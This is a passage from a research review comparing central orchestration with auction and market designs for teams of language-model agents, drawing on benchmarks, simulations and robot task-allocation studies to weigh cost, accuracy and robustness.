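| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
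| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

The formula explains why GPT-5.2 hardly ever won. The model put its chance of success at 63% on average, and at that figure the penalty alone pushes its price to about $1.16, above anything on offer. At its true success rate, the price would have been about $0.48. Gemini's overconfidence helped it here only because every model solved most of the problems, so bidding too low cost little.

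The two Claude models' forecasts were about right on average, and they were the only ones that beat simply quoting the model's overall success rate. Even so, the two models earned less than a third of the possible profit, because they couldn't predict which tasks they would fail. Forecasts of token use were much worse. Gemini predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Showing the models a summary of their past results made their forecasts more accurate but left their average profit almost unchanged.

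Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 of the problems in a working system, where a formula chose the winner from its asking price, stated chance of success and expected cost. The market solved 29 problems, against 24 for GPT-5.2 alone and 27 for a central router, a single model that read each task and assigned a worker. A repeat of the market solved only 23, mainly because the overconfident Gemini won too many jobs. A version that gave bidders their own track records solved 28. The two runs of the same market differed by six problems, more than either run differed from the router, so the experiment can't show whether the market or the router is better. Being able to run and revise code made a larger difference, since GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same problems when it could do so.

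### Paying the previous agent

So far each task has had only one step. When a task has several, an agent that does an early step well may earn nothing for it until much later. The computer scientist John Holland proposed a market solution in 1985, the *bucket brigade*, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. At each step, agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

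Suppose a searcher finds sources, a reader extracts facts from them and a writer produces an answer worth 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 3 to the operator | 5 from the reader | 2 |
| Reader | 5 to the searcher | 8 from the writer | 3 |
| Writer | 8 to the reader | 10 for the answer | 2 |

The searcher earns its profit before the writing starts. If it had found useless sources, the reader would have had no reason to pay for them and the searcher would have lost 3. These payments are a form of credit assignment that, unlike a difference reward, doesn't require anyone to work out what would have happened without the searcher. Eric Baum extended the idea in the 1990s with a program called Hayek, which removed agents that went broke and introduced new ones.

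Neither Holland nor Baum proved that the agents' pursuit of profit would produce the best joint result. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, found a version for which they could prove part of this. They hold a second-price auction at every step, and the winner's profit is

reward for this step + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step),

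where γ is the discount factor. Call the value of a turn the total reward that the team can expect if this agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. If every agent bids that value, the highest bidder at each step is the one that an ideal central planner would choose. The second-price rule gives an agent a reason to bid this way as long as the agents after it do too. Honest bidding is therefore an equilibrium, and it produces the best joint policy.

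The market has a problem because a buyer pays the second-highest bid while the seller receives the highest. Suppose a half-finished report is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the next. The first agent can bid 50 and still pay only 1. The seller receives 50, so agents earlier in the chain learn to pay inflated prices for the chance to produce such reports, and the operator has to cover the missing 49. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they give every agent an identical copy. The two copies value the report equally, so at the equilibrium where agents bid truthfully, both bid 5, and the winner pays the same 5 that the seller receives.

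Copies also help agents avoid bad equilibria. Suppose a turn is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither gains by changing its bid. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. A copy gives each agent a close rival, which makes this outcome less likely during learning but doesn't rule it out. As with potential-based shaping, the theorem identifies a good equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach it.

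In a small test, agents had to move along a row of six positions to collect a reward at the far end. Without copies of the agents, none of the payment rules led them to the best route. Some bids fell towards zero, and under the ordinary second-price rule the agent that moved the wrong way bid more than the one that moved the right way. It still did so with copies, because the learned bids were partly random and the copies didn't bid exactly alike. Agents learned most efficiently with copies and a modified rule under which the seller received only what the buyer paid.

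### How many buyers a market needs

Using copies of an agent makes sense in a laboratory but not in a market with real owners. If two identical agents compete, the winner pays the turn's full value and makes no profit, so its owner has no reason to take part. An owner also wouldn't volunteer a copy to compete with its own agent. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* whether agents that are similar but not identical provide enough competition. They mostly used first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. An agent that values a turn at 10 might bid 8 and keep 2 if it wins, but it risks losing to a bid of 9.

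The first simulation was of a network of translators, each translating one particular language into another. Going from French to English through Spanish cost $0.02, compared with $0.50 directly, and a completed job earned $1. With a single translator for each pair of languages, the network collapsed. Only one agent could buy a Spanish text, so it bid almost nothing for it. The agent that had translated the text from French couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt, which left the agents before it with one fewer buyer. The losses spread backwards until no agent could work at a profit. An ordinary second-price auction would have kept the sellers in business only if the operator had added money, for example $0.88 for each Spanish text.

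Adding a second translator with slightly different costs on every route restored the cheap path under two of the four bidding methods tested. With four translators on every route, all the methods worked. This need for competing agents is a problem for specialised teams, because an agent with a unique skill may also be the only buyer for another agent's work.

The main test with language models was a set of research questions about fictional companies. The answers were in four collections of documents: an encyclopedia, news, technical journals and social media. Two agents with different search styles competed to search each collection, and other agents wrote the final answer. The baseline was a central agent that could search all four collections in up to eight steps.

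| System | Questions answered correctly | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Central agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market, same model, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| Market, same model, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 cents |
| Central agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 cents |

When agents bid using mirror descent, the market closed most of the performance gap to a stronger model at about a tenth of that model's cost, though it cost nearly three times as much as a central agent running on the market's own model. The market did worse than that central agent when bidders used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Under mirror descent, an agent bids a larger fraction of its estimated value after it loses and a smaller one after it wins. PPO compares each profit with the agent's past average. As competition increased and margins shrank, even winning bids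 earned less than that average, so agents learned to bid too little.

Gemp and colleagues give each agent a small trained program that sets these prices by bidding on its behalf. They cite MarketBench as the reason for not having the language models bid. A central model called the assessor reads the question and everything the agents have found, then scores each agent from 0 to 10 for its usefulness at the next step. Each agent's program bases its bid on that score and doesn't read the documents itself.

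The assessor's instructions also fix much of the order of work. Until the necessary facts are there, the assessor must score the answer-writing agent 0 or 1 and the search agents 8 to 10. This is very close to what an orchestrator does. The central agent in the comparison had no such adviser, so the 25-point lead reflects the assessor as well as the market. Letting the highest-scoring agent act without any bidding would show how much the prices add.

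The market's advantage also depends on the task. On HotpotQA, where each answer needs facts from two of ten paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and a central agent on the same model scored 84.8%. The market cost about eight times as much, almost entirely because of the assessor. Its lead was larger on competition mathematics, where agents bid either to improve a draft solution or to submit it, so the bidding also determines when to stop. The market answered 74.83% of problems correctly, compared with 72.59% for an orchestrator prompted to make the same choice, and both requested a similar number of revisions.

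### An economy that replaces its agents

In the markets above, the set of agents stays the same. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, followed Baum in letting agents go bankrupt and reproduce. Every agent runs on the same unchanging language model. What distinguishes it is a prompt that says when it should wake up, a prompt that says what to do, a bid and its current wealth W. Among the agents that wake up at a given step, the one with the highest bid b acts, and the wealth of two agents changes:

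W(winner) ← W(winner) − b + reward for this step

W(previous winner) ← W(previous winner) + b.

Each agent also pays a periodic rent, and the system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero. It replaces deleted agents by making slightly altered copies of the richest agents, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, and by rewriting the prompts of failed agents to correct their mistakes, which they call exploration.

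Each agent's bid is fixed when it enters the market. The bid is set just above the highest competing bid at the first auction the agent can enter, which guarantees it one trial. Prices therefore change only as agents enter and leave. An agent that bids more than its turns are worth loses money and disappears, while altered copies of a profitable agent enter with a slightly higher bid. The team tried other schemes, including letting the language model choose the bids, but the fixed rule worked best. After training, payments and bankruptcies stop, leaving essentially a ranking of agents and the conditions that activate each one.

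Qi and colleagues report improvements on five kinds of task, but several of their main figures come from the best run. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agents were based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, specialised in planning, solving or checking, and could write only short messages. They scored 15.9% at the start and 57.0% in their best run, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent on the same model. The average across runs was 43.9%, so a user who trained one such economy should expect it to do worse than the single agent. On a set of very hard research questions, the agents averaged 8.5% and reached 20.0% in their best run, while a rival system of self-improving agents averaged 1.8% and reached 5.0%.

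The evidence is better in computer engineering. When agents had to arrange calculations on a chip to save time and energy, with lower scores being better, the economy's average score was 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent on the same model and 80.2 for a specialised design method. In a task about moving data cheaply between cloud services, the economy's average cost was 673, compared with 930 for a single evolving program and 999 for the best of many separate attempts by a team without a market.

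Removing parts of the economy shows which ones matter for answering questions about company filings when each of the economy's agents can use only one tool.

| System | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No rewriting of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

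The test had only 20 questions, so each was worth 5 points. Removing the auction lowered the score by less than that on average, and the economy without it still scored higher than the single agent. Replacing agents had a much larger effect. The results therefore support trying many prompts and keeping the good ones, but provide little evidence about whether an auction is a good way to choose who acts. It's also unclear how the economy would handle collusion, since payments within a cartel cancel out and bankruptcy removes the cartel only if it loses money overall.

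### Training the agents to bid

Several of the same researchers then dropped the frozen bids. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, train each agent's model both to act and to bid. A bid is now a share, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2, of whatever value the agent's turn leads to. The highest bidder acts and promises to pass that share back to the agent that acted before it. With r_t for the reward at turn t and b_t for the winning bid, the value that reaches turn t is

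v_t = r_t + b_{t+1} v_{t+1},

and the agent that acted is trained on the part it keeps, (1 − b_t) v_t.

Suppose three agents play the video game Minecraft as a team. A Logger chops wood for a reward of 1, a Miner digs for ore and earns nothing, and a Smith makes an iron pickaxe for a reward of 30. Their winning bids are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and each agent passes back the fraction it bid. The Smith keeps 6 of its 30 and passes 24 to the Miner. The Miner keeps 14.4 and passes 9.6 to the Logger. The Logger adds its own 1 to make 10.6 and keeps 2.12, and the system discards the rest. The Miner gets the most credit, although the game gave it nothing, because it bid less than the Smith and so kept a larger share.

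Bids are trained differently. When at least two agents want a turn, the system later returns to that moment in the game and samples new bids from the winner until one falls below the runner-up's. The runner-up then acts, and the game continues to the end. If the team earns more this way, the original winner learns to prefer the lower bid in that situation. Otherwise, it learns to prefer the higher one. Like C3's tests of alternative messages, this works only if the system can restore the situation exactly.

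The agents also don't bid for private profit, because their bidding is trained on what the whole team earns. The system is a market in form, but its incentives are closer to those of ordinary cooperative learning. This training removes the motive to bid strategically, but only because one developer trains all the agents. Owners with competing interests would have no reason to accept it.

On the Minecraft task, the three agents averaged 41.5 of a possible 140 points in 32 worlds they hadn't trained on. A single agent trained with the same amount of compute scored 20.3. To test the bidding separately, Xu and colleagues kept the trained agents and changed only the method for choosing which agent acts.

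| Method of choosing who acts | Average points |
|---|---|
| Trained bids | 41.5 |
| Graph-of-Agents, which selects agents through a graph | 25.4 |
| Taking turns | 23.8 |
| AgentNet, a decentralised routing method | 20.9 |
| Bids from before this training | 27.2 |

Each average has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so the lead is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 16 points. The comparison also favours the trained bids, because the agents learned to act while those bids determined their turns. A separate test avoided that problem by training a team to take turns from the start. That team reached only about 15 points, while the bidding team reached about 42 with the same amount of computing. When bids determined which agent acted but random numbers determined the credit, the team reached 31. Learned bids therefore seem to help with both choosing agents and assigning credit.

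Training changed the division of work without anyone programming the shift. Near the end of a game, the Logger's share of turns fell from about 80% to 45% and the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%, which makes sense because the later stages need ore more than wood.

Xu and colleagues also tested how well the team coped when agents dropped out. With a 90% chance that an agent was unavailable, a team of three averaged about 19 points, and a team of 12, with four copies of each agent, averaged about 33. Much of the gain comes from redundancy. If agents drop out independently, a role with one copy is filled 10% of the time, and a role with four copies 34%. A dispatcher with four Miners would also have a spare when one failed. The test compares a small market with a large one, so it doesn't show that a market copes better than an orchestrator.

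### What remains central

All of these systems leave some decisions to the agents, but the designer or a central program still makes others that an orchestrator would make.

| System | What the agents' bids or reports settle | What a designer or central program still does |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | The estimates of time or cost | Values the parcels, computes the allocation and pays |
| Chang and colleagues | Who acts at each step | Defines each agent's skill, copies the agents and sets the task's reward |
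| MarketBench's working system | Part of the score that picks a worker | Sets the scoring formula, pays for computing and checks the work |
| Gemp and colleagues | Who acts, given the scores, and sometimes when to stop | Defines the roles, scores every agent at every step and judges the answer |
| Economy of Minds | Who acts, and which prompts survive | Writes the first roles and sets the bidding rule, rent and rewards |
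| Xu and colleagues | Who acts, and how credit is shared | Limits each role's actions, rewards 12 milestones and trains the team |

The last row contains the most detailed design. Xu and colleagues' Smith may only craft, equip or smelt, and its instructions define each bid level. The milestone rewards also follow the sequence from logs to an iron pickaxe, so the designers had broken down the goal before the market opened. The bids only determined which agent should act in the current situation.

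That is part of an orchestrator's job, and the trained bids worked well for it in the Minecraft tests. The harder parts are interpreting a new request and turning it into suitable tasks, and none of these experiments used a market for them. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a marketplace for AI agents that explicitly separates these jobs. One platform would turn a person's goals into tasks, another would track agents' performance, and a central exchange would collect the bids and choose the winner.

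Bidding also takes extra computation each time, because every bidder has to examine the situation before anyone acts. In MarketBench's first comparison, the market used 5.8 million tokens and GPT-5.2 alone used 4.4 million, though some of that difference came from second attempts. A principal that owns all the agents and has records of their past work can probably avoid this extra computation by using a router. The case for a market is stronger when the agents have different owners and know things about their costs that the principal can't observe. Even then, Fradkin and Krishnan recommend weighting each bid by the accuracy of the bidder's earlier forecasts, and someone the bidders trust would have to keep that record.

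## Which approach works better when the two are compared?

Neither approach works better in every setting. In the largest controlled comparison of language-model teams, an orchestrated team and a team of debating equals succeeded about equally often, and a single agent did just as well on average. Simulations of organisations and robots show clearer differences, but which approach does better depends on the agents' rewards and the accuracy of their information.

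### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from three companies, six benchmarks and five architectures:

- a single agent
- three *independent* agents that never communicate, with a program that joins their answers without comparing them
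- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks their work
- a *decentralised* team, in which three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator but also lets subagents exchange some messages directly

All five setups had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with three of the teams. On financial analysis, for example, the single agent's success rate was 34.9% and the orchestrated team's was 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

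| Task | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6% | +1.7% |

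The task matters far more than the architecture. Every kind of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis, where separate agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations, but much worse at crafting in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the only necessary step.

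The orchestrated and debating teams performed about equally well, with average success rates of 46.3% and 47.7%, and the single agent's was 46.6%. In web browsing, the usual example in favour of peers, the gain from debate was only about 3 percentage points, and it was inconsistent across newer models. Debate beat orchestration with Gemini 3 Pro (50% against 44%), lost with Gemini 3 Flash (40% against 48%) and tied with GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues suggest that debate suits searches with many possible directions. The last two rows of the table are imprecise because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

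Coordination can add many turns to a task, especially in a hybrid team. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues measure *overhead* as the extra turns a team takes compared with one agent, which was 285% for the orchestrated team and 515% for the hybrid. The hybrid's average success rate was 45.2%, slightly but not significantly below the orchestrated team's. Hybrid teams also had many more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments (12.4%, against 1.8% with an orchestrator alone and 3.2% with debate). At crafting, the hybrid did better than the other teams but still 39.1% worse than one agent.

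A further experiment mixed strong and weak models on the web-browsing tasks. With each company's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents (42% against 37% for Claude models). The differences are small, but they count against the idea that a principal should always put its best model in charge.

Kim and colleagues describe the systems as matched for compute, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but their own settings cast some doubt on this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 and three orchestrated subagents 45. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as either team, so the three systems can't have had both equal token use and equal success rates. If the teams did have more compute, their losses are more convincing and their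 gains less so.

### What the error figures measure

The study's best-known figures are for *error amplification*, which was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrated team, with the single agent set at 1. These figures suggest that central checking limits the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated amplification from the tokens in each run's record, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. When counted by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, since the single agent already failed more than half of its tasks. The token-based estimates also didn't significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for overhead and the other coordination measures.

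Agents sometimes overlook a fact that they or a teammate have already established. The rate of such omissions was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% for agents under an orchestrator. Self-contradictions followed the same order, at 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. Most of the reduction in these errors therefore comes from having another agent look at the work, and a central checker adds a smaller improvement.

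### A poor forecast can still pick the right team

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, how well one agent does alone, and measures such as overhead. On configurations they left out of the fitting, the equation explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). Yet it picked the best of the five architectures in 87% of these cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

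These results are compatible because choosing an architecture only requires ranking the options correctly, not predicting their exact success rates. Suppose the true success rates are 30% for one agent, 40% for an orchestrated team and 35% for a debating team, and the equation predicts 50%, 60% and 55%. Every prediction is 20 points too high, but the orchestrated team still has the highest predicted rate.

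The 87% applies only to the kinds of task already in the data. The equation predicted success rates poorly on a new benchmark. For each of GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best, with a 56% success rate. The hybrid actually scored between 39% and 44%, and an orchestrated or debating team did best with all three models.

The equation also produced the study's most quoted rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

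0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Within that range alone, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

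Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, which seems too strong. The term that creates the threshold narrowly fails both of their stricter statistical tests. The term that passes both shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The rule does have some separate support, since it was correct in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks. With an orchestrated team, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35% at fixing software issues, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. The direction of the effect is probably right, but the 45% threshold is only a rough guide.

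### Whether a team beats one agent at all

When a team of agents outperforms a single attempt by one agent, as in Anthropic's 90.2% gain, the improvement may come from extra computing rather than good teamwork. A simple alternative is to compare the team with the most common answer from one model asked the same question five times.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from earlier tests of debate. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a majority vote among five agents' answers before debating was right 74.7% of the time, but after debating the agents were right 71.5% of the time, a loss of about 3 points. Debate seems to help if it is compared only with a single answer, which was right 67.0% of the time.

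It also used many more tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of tokens in a single call that belong to the answer and not to the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 1/2, this comes to 20 answers. A fair opponent for the debate would therefore be a vote among 20 answers.

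The same paper audits nine studies, including Kim and colleagues'. Teams did worse in all eight studies that compared them with a single agent given repeated samples or a matched budget, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They did better in the ninth, which used a different kind of baseline. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that what researchers hold constant decides the outcome when agents talk to users, because most of the cost there comes from the text that agents read.

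Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives two reasons why discussion between agents may not help. If all the agents start with the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer, although discussion may still help them use what they have. Agents can also argue each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 20% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 40% start out right, 50% are right after one round. If 80% start out right, only 70% are. The share stays the same at 60%, and above that each round lowers it. For debating teams, at least, this could explain why Kim and colleagues found smaller gains where a single agent already did well.

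Messages between agents can add information only if the agents hold different evidence, but different evidence doesn't guarantee that they will. In the paper's experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence scored below random guessing after a debate. The experiment used one open-weight model, and stronger models may share evidence better.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design and orchestrate a team of agents. A vote among five answers from one model usually matched or beat these teams, which cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents in these teams often collaborated little. In one system running on GPT-5, they agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. In another, half of the 14 final designs ran the same prompt three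 times and combined the answers.

The researchers then built a task that ought to suit a team. Each problem is to work out, from 30 days of share prices and several investors' trades, which investor could have reached a profit target first or last. GPT-5 with five votes scored 57.0%. The best automatically designed team scored 6.0 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. A team the researchers designed themselves scored 96.5% at about the same cost as voting. In that team, a program ran a separate chain of agents for each investor and then compared the results itself. In each chain, one agent found the prices and another did the calculations.

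This is the strongest case for top-down design among these studies, although some of the gain must come from letting ordinary code do the final comparison, and the designers knew the structure of the task in advance. The result shows how much a good decomposition can help, but the automatic systems show that a central planner won't necessarily find one.

With newer models, the difference between one agent and a simple team can be very small. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which a planner directs an executor, on 729 business tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair succeeded 74.8% of the time at $0.80 per task, and the single agent 72.7% at $0.56. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rates were 78.8% and 78.7%, and the pair took about 50% longer. Adding a planner brought little benefit, but it didn't lower scores even though both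 models were far above the 45% threshold.

Teams may still be useful for work too large for one context window. In the equal-budget SwarmBench test, a team led by Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single Haiku agent on long documents and broad web search.

### When the rewards change as well

Kim and colleagues' study tests the effect of who controls the work, but it provides almost no evidence about incentives. Its decentralised agents debate and reach a consensus, but none of them bids for a task, receives a payment or learns from a local reward. A tie between orchestration and debate therefore doesn't show that top-down and bottom-up alignment work equally well overall.

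Leitner (2023), in *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, varies both the rewards and who allocates the tasks, though with much simpler agents. Five simulated agents share 15 yes-or-no decisions, starting with three each. The value of each decision can depend on other decisions, including those of other agents, and the organisation's performance is the average value of all 15. In most periods, each agent considers changing one of its decisions and does so if this would raise its reward, assuming that the others stay the same. An agent's reward is

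a × (average value of its own decisions) + (1 − a) × (average value of everyone else's).

When an agent controls three of the 15 decisions, setting a to 0.2 makes its reward equal to the organisation's performance, G. Suppose a change would raise the average value of the agent's own decisions by 0.10 and lower the average value of the other agents' decisions by 0.05. G and the agent's reward would both fall by 0.02, so the agent would not make the change. It would make the change if a were 1, because its reward would then rise by 0.10.

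The allocation of decisions never changes in the top-down version, while agents in the bottom-up versions can trade decisions every 5 to 35 periods. Under one trading rule, an agent offers its least valuable decision, and agents with spare capacity bid their estimates of its worth in a second-price auction. Under the other, agents try to collect decisions that seem to depend on one another.

When rewards depended mostly on the rest of the group, trading by value beat both the fixed allocation and the other trading rule in all eight patterns of dependence that Leitner tested. Its lead was largest when agents' decisions depended on those of other agents. This advantage disappeared as rewards became more individual. With highly individual rewards, trading by value was the worst of the three, and the fixed allocation was the best in almost every case. When the decisions fell into nearly separate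 blocks, the balance between individual and group rewards made little difference.

The fixed allocation keeps many connected decisions with the same agent, so a self-interested agent bears more of the consequences of its own choices. Agents that traded decisions usually split up connected ones more than the fixed allocation did, yet they still outperformed it under group rewards. A good division of tasks can therefore partly substitute for a good reward, and vice versa. A principal that can't improve the agents' rewards has more reason to divide tasks carefully.

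Trading may work because it keeps changing which decisions an agent considers together, which could help the group move out of combinations that no agent could improve alone. This is more likely than Leitner's suggestion that agents end up with the tasks they do best, because in the model a decision is worth the same whoever makes it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the top-down approach, because its allocation fits only the simplest pattern perfectly and can't change during the run. An orchestrator that learned from results could also reassign decisions, so some of self-allocation's advantage may come simply from being able to adapt.

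*Collaborative search and autonomous task allocation in organizations of learning agents* (Leitner, 2022), a related simulation study, found a similar interaction. Complexity did the most damage when agents allocated their own tasks and were rewarded individually. Letting neighbouring agents make some choices jointly helped make up for a poor allocation.

### Robots that misjudge distances

For robots, the quality of information can matter more than the choice of rule for allocating tasks. *A Comparative Study of Market-Based and Threshold-Based Task Allocation* (Kalra and Martinoli, 2006) simulated teams of 10, 20 or 40 robots that had to reach events scattered over a field of 100 by 100 units. Whenever a robot dealt with an event, a new one appeared elsewhere.

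In the market version, robots bid their distance to the nearest unassigned event, and an auctioneer assigned events to the robots with the shortest distances first. In the threshold version, each robot went to the nearest event if it was close enough, without sending any messages. Both are bottom-up by this report's definition, but the market version is more centralized because an auctioneer compares the bids.

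With accurate information, the market method always handled more events than the other method, and its robots travelled less. Kalra and Martinoli then added random errors to the robots' estimates of their own positions. Both got worse, and once the errors had a standard deviation of about 8 units, the two methods handled the same number of events.

For example, suppose one robot is 10 units from an event and another is 14 units away. If each reported distance has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the auctioneer picks the farther robot about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 8, it does so about 36% of the time. Comparing the robots then helps little, but the auction still takes just as many messages. With 40 robots and 20 events, a round of auctions can involve up to 800 bids, plus winner announcements.

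Limited radio range did much less harm. A team of 40 robots needed a range of only 10 to 15 units to handle as many events as it could with unlimited range, because the robots competing for an event were usually near one another. With no communication, each robot was the only bidder in its own auction, so the market behaved like the threshold rule but required more computation.

These results support the claim that when robots have only local information, self-organised and negotiated allocation perform about equally, but self-organised allocation uses far fewer resources. Jang and colleagues summarise the research more strongly, as showing that self-organised allocation outperforms negotiated allocation in that setting. The robots were points in a simulation, and each could take only one task at a time, which removes one advantage of a market, the ability to plan a sequence of jobs.

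### Conditions that should decide the choice

The decision to use a team, and then the choice of who controls it, should depend mainly on whether the task splits into independent parts. Kim and colleagues found that their financial task suited every kind of team but their crafting task suited none. If the parts are independent, a simple fixed plan is usually enough. If they depend on one another, one agent should do the whole job where it can. If the job is too large for one agent, Leitner's results favour either group rewards or an allocation that keeps connected parts together.

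Central allocation is more attractive when the centre can compare agents reliably. Accurate bids can make this possible even when the information is local. When the reports are too noisy to rank the agents, as with Kalra and Martinoli's robots, a local rule performs as well using fewer resources.

Local rules have an advantage when communication adds a lot of overhead, but only if they let agents act without exchanging messages. Removing the orchestrator isn't enough if the agents debate instead, since debating teams had nearly as much overhead as orchestrated ones (263% against 285%). The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. If Kim and colleagues' trend continued, six agents would need about 69 turns and ten would need 157. They fitted the trend to very small teams, so these figures are guesses.

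Checking is worth more when an unchecked error costs more. If overlooking an established fact costs the principal $50, and the omission rates above are per task, an orchestrator would save about $7.90 per task compared with independent agents, but only $1.45 compared with debating agents. High stakes are therefore a strong reason to have work checked, but a weaker reason to have a central agent check it.

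The principal's options depend on who owns the agents. If the principal owns them all, it can give them group rewards and let them allocate tasks among themselves, which was the best combination in Leitner's simulations. If other people own the agents, their rewards will probably be individual, and central allocation did better in the simulations when rewards were individual. But Leitner's agents could not refuse their assignments or misreport their costs under the fixed allocation. Outside agents may do either, so the principal would also need payments such as those of the VCG rule.

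## Are hybrid designs the most robust?

The evidence doesn't show that hybrid designs are the most robust in general. In a hybrid design, a centre sets some decisions, limits or incentives, and agents settle the rest locally. In the most direct test with faulty language-model agents, teams that mixed command with discussion lost the least performance, probably because several of their agents attempted the same task. In a study of fifteen settings between central and decentralised control, an intermediate setting usually scored highest, but most of the gain probably came from breaking the task into pieces. How well a hybrid copes also depends on the type of failure.

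### What robustness means

A system is robust to a disturbance if the system objective, G, stays high during it. Four kinds of disturbance matter here. An agent can fail, as when robot A breaks down. Information can be wrong, as when the map shows a closed ramp as open. Agents can act strategically, as when B's owner exaggerates its travel times. Or the environment can change, as when parcels start coming from a different depot. Protection against one of these may not help with another. For example, a spare robot makes up for a breakdown, but it will follow the same false map.

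Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish robustness from *resilience*, the ability to recover once the disturbance is over. Suppose a fleet of robots that delivers 100 parcels an hour loses its radio for one hour. Under one design, the fleet delivers 80 parcels in that hour but stays at 80 an hour afterwards because its robots have settled in the wrong districts. Under another, it delivers only 40 but returns to 100 an hour as soon as the radio works. The first design is more robust and the second more resilient. More than two hours after the radio returns, the second has delivered more parcels in total.

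Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance and found that robustness to one kind didn't carry over to others. For example, a team that coped with noise in every agent's actions could fail when noise affected what a single agent observed. Calling one design "the most robust" therefore means little without specifying the disturbance.

### The case for hybrids

The usual argument for hybrids has four premises.

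1. The centre knows the goal but not the local facts.
2. The agents know the local facts but not the goal.
3. A design can join the two kinds of knowledge.
4. Each layer catches errors that the other makes.

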